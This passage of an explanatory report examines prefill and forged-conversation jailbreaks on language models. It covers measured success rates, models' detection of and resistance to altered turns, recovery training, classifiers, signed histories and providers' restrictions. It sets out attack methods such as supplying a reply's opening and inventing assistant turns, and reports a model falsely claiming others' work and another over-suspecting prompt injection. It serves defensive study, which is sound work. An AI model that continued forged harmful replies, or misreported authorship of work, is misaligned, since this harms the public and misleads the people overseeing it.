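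The results also depend heavily on the judges. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best-strategy rate was 88% according to one judge and 97% according to the other, but only 32% when both had to agree on the same reply. The published figures require this agreement, so they may well understate how often prefill worked, especially on the models that appear most robust.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required weapons experts. Struppek and colleagues expect most were, because the models are generally accurate on harmless questions. Their evidence is mixed. GPT-OSS-120B lost 10 to 54 percentage points on a mathematics test when its reasoning was skipped, depending on the strategy, but the Qwen3-Next models mostly lost little or nothing. Most of the harmful requests asked for general information, so the results don't show how prefill would affect long technical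 projects, where a small error could ruin the outcome.

### Why hosted models look so much safer

In a 2026 test for the security company TrendAI, Kien Do tried prefill on 11 models, most of them hosted by large companies. For three of these, the service rejected the prefill before it reached the model. On the others, prefill succeeded far less often than on open-weight models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable, with a success rate of 15.7%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 8.3%. The rate was 1.4% for GPT-4o, which Do reached through Microsoft's Azure service, and 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

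These figures may not show that hosted models resist prefill much better than open-weight ones, although they seem to. Struppek and colleagues had already tested one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, and when Do tested it too, the result was very different.

| | Struppek and colleagues | Do |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 179, mostly about weapons | Malicious code, and disclosure of the system prompt |
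| What the rate measures | Share of requests unlocked in at least one of several tries | Share of 420 single attempts that worked |
| Choice of strategy | Best one, or any of 23 | Average over 14 variants |
| Comparison with plain requests | Yes, with as many tries | None reported |
| Result for Qwen3-32B | 81.6% for the best strategy, 97.8% for any | 3.3% |

The difference in counting could account for much of this gap. Do's 420 attempts on Qwen3-32B produced 14 successes. With 14 variants, that is 30 attempts for each. If all 14 successes had come from one variant, that variant's success rate would have been 47%, while the average across all variants would still have been 3.3%. Do doesn't report results for each variant, so this is only an illustration of how the same results can give a high or low success rate depending on how they are counted.

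The tasks differed too. Some of Do's requests were for hardly dangerous things, and one of the published successes is a textbook line of code that makes a web page display a pop-up message. Others were for a model's hidden instructions, which a company may want to keep private but whose release seldom hurts anyone. To learn whether Gemini is safer than Kimi, someone would need to test both with the same requests, number of tries and judges.

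Even so, every hosted model that received the prefill complied at least twice, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A success rate of 15.7% per attempt is not low when each attempt costs almost nothing.

### How much does prefill add to other jailbreaks?

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) measures the effect of prefill with a subtraction:

Effect of prefill = P(complies | request and prefill) − P(complies | request alone)

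With the figures for five tries and the best strategy, this gives 84 percentage points for Kimi-K2-Thinking but only 43 for DeepSeek-R1, which answered more than half of the harmful requests anyway. The subtraction compares prefill with asking plainly. Someone determined to get harmful help won't stop at asking plainly, so a provider deciding whether to allow prefill needs a different comparison:

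Added risk = P(success with every method) − P(success with every method except prefill)

Prefill can add at most 10 percentage points to the success rate if other methods already work on 90% of requests, but it could add up to 95 if they work on only 5%.

For open-weight models, the added risk from prefill is probably small, because people can instead download "uncensored" versions of many models, whose parameters have been altered to remove refusals. Struppek and colleagues tested three of these with plain requests, trying each request five times, and the models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of them. The rates were roughly the same for the original models when the researchers used every prefill strategy. For two of the three, the uncensored version's answers were also usually more detailed.

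Outsiders can't alter a hosted model's parameters, so prefill adds more to what they can do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* that supplying the opening of the reply worked much better than adding text to the request. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Do said the company had no plans to offer prefill because "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training." In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic called the method "sometimes effective" and noted that only developers could use it.

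But the alternatives to prefilling have improved too. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested needs only a user message, and it worked on up to 52% of requests to GPT-5 models, which don't accept a prefill through OpenAI's interface. The most consequential jailbreak of 2026 was even simpler. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 after learning of a way around its safeguards. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, researchers had asked the model to repair insecure code after it refused to review the same code for weaknesses. She did not consider this a bypass, because defenders need the model to repair code. Anthropic had already stopped accepting prefills on its newer models, but the researchers' request didn't need one.

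Hosted models usually also have filters that check requests and replies, and these reduce the risk from every kind of jailbreak. None of the tests described here compared a hosted system with and without prefill while its filters were running. That comparison would give providers the most useful number, and without it the risk that prefill adds on hosted models is a matter of judgement. It is probably larger than on open-weight models and smaller than the headline success rates suggest.

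### What is known about real misuse

All these success rates come from researchers deliberately attacking models, so they show what prefill and edited histories can do but not how often criminals use them.

People appear to misuse chatbots for violence. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cites a University of Cambridge report on how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses frontier AI, and news of a Florida lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT help mass shooters. But such cases are evidence about context control only if investigators establish how the person got the answers. ChatGPT users can't write the start of the model's reply, so a harmful conversation there must have had another cause, such as persistence, a misleading request or the model's failure to refuse.

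A lack of known cases would prove little, because someone who can use a prefill on a private computer leaves no record with any company by doing so and has little reason to risk using a hosted model. Providers are in a better position to study their own services. When a developer's software sends back a conversation, the provider could compare the assistant turns with the replies its model gave, then check whether altered turns are more common among accounts it bans for dangerous requests than among other accounts.

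## Can models notice altered words and recover?

A provider could also leave conversations editable and make the model harder to mislead. Such a model would detect that someone had changed its words, or at least return to what it would otherwise have said. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* is the most detailed test of this so far. It defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone else inserted or edited.

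### A test built on harmless preferences

A model that refuses to continue a harmful reply may be reacting to the harm, so its refusal doesn't show that it noticed the tampering. To avoid this problem, the researchers used choices with nothing to refuse, such as tea or coffee. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Each model answered seven rewordings of every question, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. That left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough consistent answers to test.

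The researchers then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't prefer. They put it in the model's reasoning, in the opening of its reply (about 25 words, cut off mid-sentence), or in a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

To measure detection, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer without reasoning first. To measure resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the model's final answer had moved away from the inserted position.

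When asked which it preferred, Opus 4.5 consistently chose a wildflower garden over a manicured lawn. The researchers then inserted a reply praising the lawn into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and asked for a final choice. Opus 4.5 switched back to wildflowers but treated the invented answer as its own, explaining, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued."

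| What the researchers altered | Opus 4.5 detected it | Detected it but went along | Resisted without detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| The opening of its reply | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned text that it had really written. To combine both kinds of error, the researchers used balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of altered text flagged + share of genuine text accepted)

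A model that always identifies the text as its own would score 50%. Opus 4.5 flagged 35% of altered openings and accepted all genuine text, which gives it a score of about 68%. For earlier replies it scored about 55%, barely above that baseline. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected almost no altered text.

These figures are low partly because the question was short and the model had to answer immediately. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of altered reasoning. Changes to earlier replies, which matter most for edited histories, remained harder to detect. Even when the model could think first or was told how tampering works, its balanced accuracy on these replies reached only 69% to 72%.

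### Resisting without noticing

Opus 4.5 detected an alteration without resisting it, or resisted it without detecting it, in 32% to 40% of its trials, depending on what the researchers had altered. Across all eight models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated.

Resistance matters more than detection for preventing misuse. A model may recognise a forged opening and continue it anyway, which still gives the user the help they wanted. A model that refuses to continue withholds that help, even if it wrongly believes that it wrote the opening itself and then changed its mind. Detection is more useful to a company that wants to investigate the user's account.

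A model can strongly resist altered reasoning even when it fails to detect the alteration. The researchers repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and about behaviour such as seeking power. Opus 4.5 resisted altered reasoning 87% of the time, up from 49% in the test on harmless preferences, but its detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. It almost never identified the text as someone else's. In one case, it reversed an invented reply that condemned a person for waking their niece for school, and apologised for "overthinking it to an absurd degree."

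This resistance depends on the model having a firm view. Opus 4.5 resisted less on questions it answered less consistently, though it detected tampering about as often. I therefore expect it to do worse when a forged turn concerns something it has no view on, such as what the user agreed to an hour ago.

### What gives an altered turn away

Models seem to detect tampering mainly from clues that an editor could remove or that could appear by accident.

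Writing style can affect whether a model notices inserted text. When another model rephrased the text without changing its argument, the odds that Claude models would detect it rose by a factor of 5 to 23. Rephrasing made no difference to detection by Gemini 3 Flash, and it had little consistent effect on whether any model resisted. In tests of absurd styles, Opus 4.5 detected 93% of insertions written in pirate dialect, while DeepSeek V3 detected none.

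When the inserted text imitated examples of Opus 4.5's own writing, detection fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. Resistance fell less. This makes detection a weak defense against a determined person, who can easily get examples of the model's writing.

Even the 95% figure for altered reasoning may partly reflect how the text was presented. Outsiders can't write in the real hidden reasoning of closed models, so the researchers put the text in a visible block labelled as thinking. When Opus 4.5 explained why it suspected such text, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, usually that label. The result might therefore not carry over to real reasoning blocks, although the model's explanations may not reflect what drove its answers.

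In tests on coding sessions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also more likely to claim a session as their own if it had succeeded. Shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Such a model would be least likely to recognize a turn as forged if the turn described a success.

Formatting can also mislead the experimenters. Their testing software had accidentally added hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages. People reading the transcripts couldn't see the tags, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence. Part of the apparent self-recognition came from these tags. Removing them cut Opus 4.5's attribution rate on ordinary chats from 34% to 10%, though the rate rose slightly on coding sessions.

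### Models rarely speak up

The tests so far relied on asking models directly about tampering, which ordinary users have no reason to do. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore includes another experiment, in which 14 models received the same 198 conversations, sometimes with one assistant turn replaced by text from another model.

When the researchers asked models how likely it was that a given turn came from elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given one replaced turn and one original, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for GPT-4.1 Mini was 34%, so it tended to rate the originals as more suspicious.

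But when the researchers asked the models to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. In one conversation about a man who denied the Holocaust, the researchers had replaced a reply with an unrelated passage about a programming tool. When asked about tampering, Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance at 100%, but when told to continue, it responded sensibly to the user's distress and ignored the passage.

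Models were also poor at identifying which sentences had changed. Opus 4.6 was the best model at judging whether a turn was suspicious, but it scored 0.12 out of 1 at identifying the changed sentences, so a company couldn't use it to highlight altered passages for users. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was much worse at detecting suspicious turns, scored 0.54.

### Training a model to recover from a bad opening

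Developers can also train resistance directly, without teaching the model to recognise tampering. Qi and colleagues, who showed that safety training often fades after the opening words, tested a remedy in the same paper. It works like this:

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a refusal.
2. Cut the harmful answer off at a random point within its first 100 tokens. In half of the examples, remove it completely.
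3. Train the model to write the refusal straight after the fragment. The model gets no practice at writing the fragment itself.
4. Mix in ordinary requests with good answers, so that the model stays useful.

In the crossword example, this would teach the cook's chatbot to continue "The" with something like "answer is outside what I can help with." If the chance that a reply starting with "The" names the river fell from 95% to 5%, prefill would rarely work. Retrying would also work less often, because the overall chance of getting the river's name on each try would fall from 2.9% to about 1.1%.

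Qi and colleagues retrained a small Llama 2 model using only 256 harmful examples. Prefills of 5 to 40 tokens produced harmful answers to between 42% and 57% of requests before the training, and between 3% and 5% afterwards. The model lost little in ordinary use, as its win rate on a standard comparison of answer quality fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The protection was weaker against other methods, and a jailbreak that adds optimised text to the request still worked 18% of the time, down from 37%.

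When a model begins a harmful reply and then refuses, the harmful fragment stays on the screen. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to retract the fragment instead. When the model has begun an unsafe reply, it produces a special signal, the software discards everything before the signal, and the model starts again. For Llama 3 8B, unsafe replies fell from 6.1% to 1.5% with no loss of helpfulness. But the method needs software that acts on the signal, and a person running an open-weight model controls that software. An app that displays words as the model writes them may also have already shown the user the unsafe opening.

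Reasoning models need to recover over a longer stretch, because they may write pages before they answer. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains for this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. A separate guard model identifies reasoning that has become unsafe, and the researchers then check whether the final answer is safe anyway:

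Recovery rate = safe final answers after unsafe reasoning / all cases of unsafe reasoning

On two collections of jailbreaks, models trained with the *Self-ReSET* method recovered substantially more often than the original models or models trained with competing methods. This held for all three base models tested.

A higher recovery rate doesn't by itself mean that a model is safer. Suppose one model reasons unsafely about 10 requests in 100 and recovers from 5 of them, while another reasons unsafely about 40 and recovers from 30. The second has the better recovery rate, 75% against 50%, but gives 10 harmful answers instead of 5. A safe final answer is also not enough to make a model safe when people can read its reasoning. In the tests by Struppek and colleagues, the models that refused only after writing harmful reasoning would count as having recovered.

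Those tests also suggest that by early 2026 recovery training had not spread far or did not hold up well. Prefill still worked on most requests to most of the large open-weight models, more than a year after Qi and colleagues published their remedy. Even good training would have limited value for open-weight models, since anyone can retrain them to undo it. Outsiders can retrain a hosted model only if the company offers that as a service, and it can then check the training data.

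### How recent Claude models score

Anthropic has treated prefill as a separate risk in its safety reports since at least 2025, when the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gave it its own section. The newer reports measure "full-turn prefill susceptibility", which is how badly a model behaves after someone has added complete harmful turns in its voice. Developers can still make this kind of alteration. The reports distinguish it from supplying an unfinished reply, which Anthropic calls more powerful and no longer generally offers to outside users on its newer models.

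Anthropic produces the scores by having one AI model investigate another. For the June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, the investigator ran about 2,900 sessions based on roughly 1,450 scenarios. It could write the system prompt, play the user, insert assistant turns and rewind the conversation. A third model scored the results on a scale that goes up to 10.

Sonnet 5 was more susceptible to inserted turns than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic described the regression as minor and the absolute rate as low. Sonnet 5 improved on most other measures, including overall resistance to misuse, so better general safety training evidently doesn't guarantee better handling of an altered history.

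Anthropic published a more recent comparison in its September report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5, but less so than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Some of the sessions also altered Mythos 5.1's reasoning, which paying customers can't do, so the score may overstate the danger from outsiders.

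These rankings are useful for comparing models within one report. They don't measure how likely a forged turn is to succeed, because the scores depend on which scenarios Anthropic chose and average mild and serious failures together. The investigator model also changed between reports, which Anthropic warns can make results incomparable. A customer deciding whether to allow edited histories would learn more from how often a fixed set of requests succeeds with and without the altered turn.

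### Judging the exchange, whoever wrote it

A classifier, a separate program that estimates whether a conversation contains dangerous help, can work without determining who wrote each turn. A forged turn may lead the main model to continue as if it had already agreed to something, but the classifier has no earlier turns of its own to stay consistent with. If the reply contains instructions for a weapon, the classifier can block them regardless of who wrote the opening.

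The classifier has to evaluate the request and the reply together. A list of quantities may look harmless without the user's request. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluate each reply in the context of the whole conversation because attackers had found ways past an earlier version that evaluated replies in isolation. The new system refused about 0.05% of real traffic.

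A classifier adds a second barrier:

P(harmful answer reaches the user) = P(model complies) × P(classifier misses it, if the model complies)

Suppose the classifier misses 2% of harmful answers. If a prefill raises the chance that the model complies from 5% to 90%, the chance that a harmful answer gets through rises from 0.1% to 1.8%. That is still an 18-fold increase, but from a much lower starting point. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the classifier catches harmful answers equally well with and without a prefill. An altered history could break that assumption, for instance by leading the model to write in an unusual form.

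Direct evidence on this is missing. Anthropic reran its behavioural audit of Fable 5.1 with the classifiers on, using about 720 conversation scenarios, but its discussion of the results doesn't address inserted turns separately. When a classifier flags a conversation, a less capable model may take over. In the rerun, Anthropic found that this made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the replacement was less well aligned, though it was also less able to give dangerous help. The replacement presumably also receives any forged turns in the history.

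Classifiers have other drawbacks. Anthropic aims the extra ones on Fable 5.1 at high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so they would not stop a forged turn from slanting advice about a medicine. Anthropic also accepts that they will block some harmless cybersecurity work. But a classifier of this kind is unlikely to flag the cook's correction to a quantity in an old recipe, whereas a model trained to distrust its history might.

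### When the correction is honest

The simplest way to make a model more suspicious is to warn it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that someone might have inserted text under its name. Detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But the model also abandoned 12% of its genuine earlier replies, compared with 1% without the warning, even though the prompt told it not to second-guess itself on every turn.

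A 12% error rate would matter a lot in practice because most histories are genuine. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100 contains a forged turn, and that the warned model resists 70% of them. In 10,000 conversations, it would resist 70 forgeries and wrongly abandon 1,188 of its own answers, so about 94% of its reversals would be mistakes. Such a mistake is harmless when the topic is wildflowers, but it could do harm if the model changes a dose or a line of working code.

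Some models may distrust their own work even without being warned. When asked who had written a series of coding sessions, Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all of them, including most of the successful ones it had written. Early users of Sonnet 5 inside Anthropic complained that it was too quick to suspect prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material such as a web page. Neither finding concerns edits by users, but both show that models can wrongly distrust text.

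None of these experiments included an honest correction, but the preference test hints at what would happen. Suppose the chatbot says that the soup keeps for ten days in the fridge, and the cook changes this to three. If "ten" was a random slip, the model has no consistent answer to return to and will probably accept the change. If the model would say ten days every time, the edit contradicts a stable answer, and Opus 4.5 resisted most in that situation. The model might then go back to ten days in its next reply, so users could find a model's most consistent errors the hardest to correct.

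The cook could avoid this by sending the correction as an ordinary message, but the mistake would then stay in the context. An app could instead keep the edit and attach a note that the user had changed the reply. Google once showed readers a similar label on reworked Gemini drafts. If the model also received the note, it would not have to guess who wrote the words. It could treat "three days" as the user's claim and disregard a forged agreement. It is uncertain whether models would act on the note, since Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can influence models more than its label does.

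## What have providers restricted, and at what cost?

A provider can reject an edited reply before it reaches the model, instead of labeling the edit and leaving the model to determine how far to trust it. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped accepting prefills on new Claude models, and in September it began rejecting some requests in which earlier turns had changed. Both changes took away tools that honest developers used. Anthropic said it made the September change to stop others from copying Claude's abilities, which is a different problem from jailbreaks.

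### Three ways to lock a conversation

The simplest restriction is to reject any request whose last turn is labeled as the assistant's. This prevents prefill, where the user writes the opening of the model's reply, and costs almost nothing to run. But it doesn't restrict earlier turns, so a user can still invent a complete assistant reply, add a user message after it, and send a request that passes the check.

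A provider can also accept a request that ends with the assistant's words but not let the model continue them. Its software marks the supplied text as a finished turn, and the model starts a new one. The prefill then becomes an invented earlier turn, and the model can still refuse in its new turn. This may partly explain why prefill so rarely worked on GPT-4o in Do's tests, since OpenAI doesn't offer the feature.

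Providers can also restrict users by keeping the conversation history on the server. The user sends only a new message, and the provider adds it to its own copy. Russinovich and Salem recommend this as a defense against invented turns. It works only if developers have to use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both make it optional.

The provider also has to keep the text, which some customers don't want. Anthropic already requires some data retention for its strongest models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* set a 30-day period for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 unless the company expressly agrees otherwise.

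Signing lets the developer keep the history while the provider checks it for changes. With each reply, the provider sends a code calculated from the conversation and a secret key. Russinovich and Salem suggest this too.

### A signature check on the soup conversation

Call the company's instruction about metric units I, the cook's request for soup Q₁, the recipe A₁, the question about dairy Q₂ and the oat-milk reply A₂. The provider has a secret key, K, and a function, F, that turns the key and any text into a number of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text changes the number unpredictably. The provider sends one signature with each reply:

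s₁ = F(K, I, Q₁, A₁)

s₂ = F(K, I, Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂)

When the cook asks another question, the cook's software sends back the whole conversation with both signatures. The provider recalculates each signature from the text it has received and accepts the request only if every assistant turn has a matching one. A forger without K would have to guess. Signatures are commonly 256 bits long, which makes the chance of a correct guess about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

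| What the cook's software sends | s₁ | s₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original conversation and a new question | Matches | Matches | Accepted |
| "Four people" changed to "ten people" | Fails | Fails | Rejected |
| "Oat milk" changed to "coconut milk" | Matches | Fails | Rejected |
| The dairy question deleted | Matches | Fails | Rejected |
| An invented reply added after the oat-milk reply | Matches | Matches | Rejected, because the invented reply has no signature |
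| The opening words of the next reply | Matches | Matches | Rejected for the same reason |
| Only the soup request and recipe, then a request for more spice | Matches | Not sent | Accepted |

The last row is a rollback, which passes the signature check because the provider signed the conversation at that point. Branching and regeneration pass for the same reason, so a signature check leaves users with most of the controls they have in consumer apps.

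The check rejects an honest correction, such as changing oat milk to coconut milk, just as it rejects a forged promise to help with a crime. A strict version would also reject the example replies that developers write by hand to show a model what they want, which Anthropic's sample code includes. A more lenient provider could accept unsigned turns but tell the model that the user supplied them.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

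A signature shows that the text is unchanged, but the text can still be unsafe. If a user gradually persuades the model to agree to something harmful, the provider signs that agreement like any other reply. The provider also signs any hidden instructions that a web page has brought into the conversation.

Signing also doesn't restrict what people write in their own messages. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested arrived in ordinary user messages, so it would have passed a signature check. Repeated tries from the same starting point would also have passed, unless the provider counted them separately.

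How much signing would help therefore depends on how much authority the assistant label adds. One small test suggests it can add a lot. Abhinav Pola gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a long series of invented exchanges, followed by questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. The model declined 1.5% of the questions when the exchanges used the interface's real labels, and all of them when the same kind of exchanges appeared as plain text with typed labels.

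Pola posted the result in a forum comment, called it a simple experiment, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. The result doesn't contradict the finding by Ye and colleagues that style can matter more than labels, because a typed transcript still looks like a transcript. Someone who imitated the model's own reasoning more carefully might have done better, even without the real labels.

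### The 2025 argument over prefill

Pola was taking part in a debate about whether Anthropic should allow prefill. It began on the forum LessWrong when Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, asked in *evhub's Shortform* what the company should be doing differently. Ted Sanders, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, proposed that Anthropic disable prefill. Sanders wrote that OpenAI had done so for safety, although it knew that customers liked the extra control.

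Sanders argued that the main providers might all agree to give up prefill, in a "race to top". Each provider that kept prefill would make the others more likely to drop the restriction. A company that removes a popular feature may lose customers to one that keeps it, so a safety measure can fail even if every company would prefer that all of them adopt it.

One reply disagreed, arguing that companies could get as much protection with fewer drawbacks. Its writer also thought that AI companies should generally not prioritise resistance to jailbreaks, except as practice for future problems, and tentatively favoured public access to models trained without refusals. But they accepted that companies would need protection against jailbreaks, or something similar, once models became somewhat better at helping people make biological weapons. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so this exception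 matters more now.

Another participant, writing as "we" about Anthropic's decision, said one reason for allowing prefill was that "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill". If these classifiers catch a harmful answer no matter how it begins, removing prefill adds little protection in the fields they cover.

Pola doubted that Anthropic had shown this, because the company's public challenge to break the classifiers seemed to allow only one prefilled turn, whereas real attackers might invent hundreds. Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

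Pola used "prefilling" to mean complete invented turns, while Sanders mainly meant an unfinished reply that the model continues. In the same thread, Sanders mentioned that OpenAI still allowed developers to invent complete replies. Pola's result is therefore evidence for checking the conversation history, but it provides little evidence on whether to ban unfinished replies, because that ban wouldn't have stopped the method Pola tested.

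Sanders was open to the objection that prefill adds little harm beyond other jailbreaks. Nobody in the exchange settled this.

### Anthropic drops prefill

About a year later, Anthropic did what Sanders had asked, though this doesn't show that the debate persuaded it. Anthropic had previously recommended prefill for routine work. In February, Tarre (2026) reported on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 4.6 for deeper coding work*. That model no longer accepted prefill, and neither did the next one, Sonnet 4.6. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Willison mentioned the loss of prefill among the fiddly details of making a plug-in work with both models.

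In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that the change came without a warning period. Requests that supplied the first characters of a data format as the start of the answer had worked on older models but now returned an error. ProAndMax wrote a small program that catches these requests and turns the supplied opening into a system instruction asking Claude to start that way. This gets old code running again, but the answer is no longer guaranteed to begin with the supplied text, because the model may not follow the instruction exactly.

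Some of the software that failed may not have been using prefill deliberately. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes silent failures and malformed requests whenever a conversation happened to end with an assistant turn. Agno, which makes tools for building agents, fixed this in April by automatically appending a user message. This makes the request acceptable, but the assistant's last words stay in the context as a complete turn, so the rule restricts little.

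### Why Anthropic began checking earlier turns

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with a rule it calls preserved thinking. According to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, the interface now checks whether each thinking block, an encrypted record of Claude's reasoning, comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it.

If each of Claude's two replies to the cook came with a thinking block, changing "four people" to "ten people" in the first message would invalidate both blocks. Changing the cream in the recipe to yoghurt would invalidate only the block from the oat-milk reply, because Claude produced the recipe's block before it wrote the recipe. The interface returns an error when a block is invalid, unless the developer has set it to drop invalid blocks.

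Dropping the thinking block lets the edited conversation through. Claude receives a recipe with yoghurt, labelled as its own message, and answers without the reasoning that was in the block. A forged agreement could pass in the same way, and an entirely invented history contains no thinking blocks to check. Preserved thinking therefore protects against false turns much less effectively than the signature check on the soup conversation.

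Anthropic presents its restriction on altering earlier turns as a way to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it shows how the stronger model reached its answer. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but users could alter earlier turns to trick Claude into revealing it in readable form. According to Anthropic, people who carry out distillation on an industrial scale use thousands of fake accounts.

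Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but it also argues that a copied model may gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. This safety argument is plausible, but it concerns what happens after someone trains another model, so it can't justify the rule as protection for the person using Claude. Anthropic hasn't published a figure for how much distillation the rule prevents.

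The company introduced the rule in stages, starting with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there.

| Claude models | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Rule applies | Rule doesn't apply |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Rule applies | Rule applies |

Developers with older accounts can choose to receive the errors on models such as Opus 5.5, so they can test their software before they have to comply. Few conversations on the new models will be exempt for having no reasoning to protect, because developers can no longer switch thinking off on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

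Anthropic also ties some thinking blocks to the account that produced them. On several of the newest models, including Fable 5.2, an unrelated account can send a block back, but Claude won't receive it. This makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue saved conversations on a new account. It also protects privacy, since a thinking block may contain personal information that someone sharing a transcript can't see.

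### What other providers allow

Anthropic's rules tie reasoning to the conversation unusually closely, but other companies also limit control. An essay republished by O'Reilly objects that no major provider lets developers write the model's reasoning, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI return only summaries of it. OpenAI asks for government identification before providing even a summary.

The table compares what each company's programming interface accepts. The details for DeepSeek and Mistral come from their 2025 documentation, and these rules change often.

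| Provider | Will the model continue an unfinished reply? | Can developers send complete replies they wrote themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, from Claude 4.6 onwards | Yes, but on the newest models an edit can invalidate later thinking blocks |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, according to Sanders in 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted prefills in Do's 2026 tests | Gemini accepted them in Microsoft's 2025 tests |
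| DeepSeek | Yes, as a beta feature | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes, as a setting on the last assistant message | Yes |

Providers had therefore only partly reached the agreement Sanders hoped for. Anthropic had joined OpenAI in not offering prefill, but developers could still get it from other companies. DeepSeek and Mistral also publish the parameters of many of their models, so blocking prefill in their own interfaces would do less to prevent its use.

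Distillation has also led companies to withhold some or all token probabilities, because a copying model learns more from them than from the chosen token. According to the O'Reilly essay, Google returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any.

When a provider hides a model's probabilities, honest developers lose a warning that an answer is uncertain. Suppose a model assigns a 51% probability to one medicine dose and 49% to another. The reply contains only the first dose and may sound certain. A developer who could see both probabilities would know to have someone check it.

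### What developers lost, and what they got instead

Anthropic has built substitutes for most of the edits its rules block, though several were still in beta at the end of 2026. Nearly all the substitutes follow the principle that developers may add to a conversation but shouldn't change what is already there.

| What the developer wants | What used to work | What Anthropic offers |
|---|---|---|
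| A fixed output format | Supplying the start of the reply, or forcing the model to use a tool | Structured outputs, which make the reply fit a specified format, or strict checking of tool inputs |
| A shorter history | Replacing old turns with the developer's own summary | A signed summary that Anthropic's interface produces |
| New instructions | Rewriting the system prompt | A system message added partway through |
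| A different set of tools | Editing the tool list at the top | A message that adds, changes or removes a tool |
| A reminder for one turn | Inserting it, then deleting it | A system message that the model receives for one turn only |

For data formats, structured outputs may be better than prefill because they enforce a valid format to the end, while prefilling an opening bracket only makes one likely. But according to the O'Reilly essay, providers mostly limit this enforcement to JSON, a common data format. The same technique could produce other formats, fill in the blanks of a form, or allow only legal chess moves.

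Without prefill, developers have no good way to regenerate only part of a response. If the eighth step of a ten-step recipe is wrong, prefill lets a developer keep the first seven and have the model rewrite the rest. Without it, the model has to rewrite all ten and may spoil a step that was right. A follow-up message can ask for a correction, but the mistake stays in the context. Losing partial regeneration affects reliability, which the essay treats as a safety matter because people use these models in medicine and law.

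Anthropic says compaction is probably the most common reason that software has to change. Many developers wrote their own programs to summarise old turns, and a summary placed before a thinking block invalidates that block. Anthropic's version of compaction can keep the latest turns word for word, and the thinking blocks in those turns stay valid under some conditions.

This gives Anthropic more control over the summary. The inbox experiment showed that an instruction missing from the summary can lead to deleted emails. Because the summary is signed, developers presumably can't insert a missing rule into it. They can repeat the rule in a later system message, but only if they know it is missing, so developers who keep a separate list of the user's constraints should continue to do so.

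### Removing secrets and hostile text

The rule is most awkward when a developer edits a conversation to make it safer, for example by deleting a password that someone pasted in or a hidden instruction from a web page that an agent opened. Anthropic's developer guide to preserved thinking allows these deletions, but tells developers to also remove every thinking block after the point where the deleted text first appeared.

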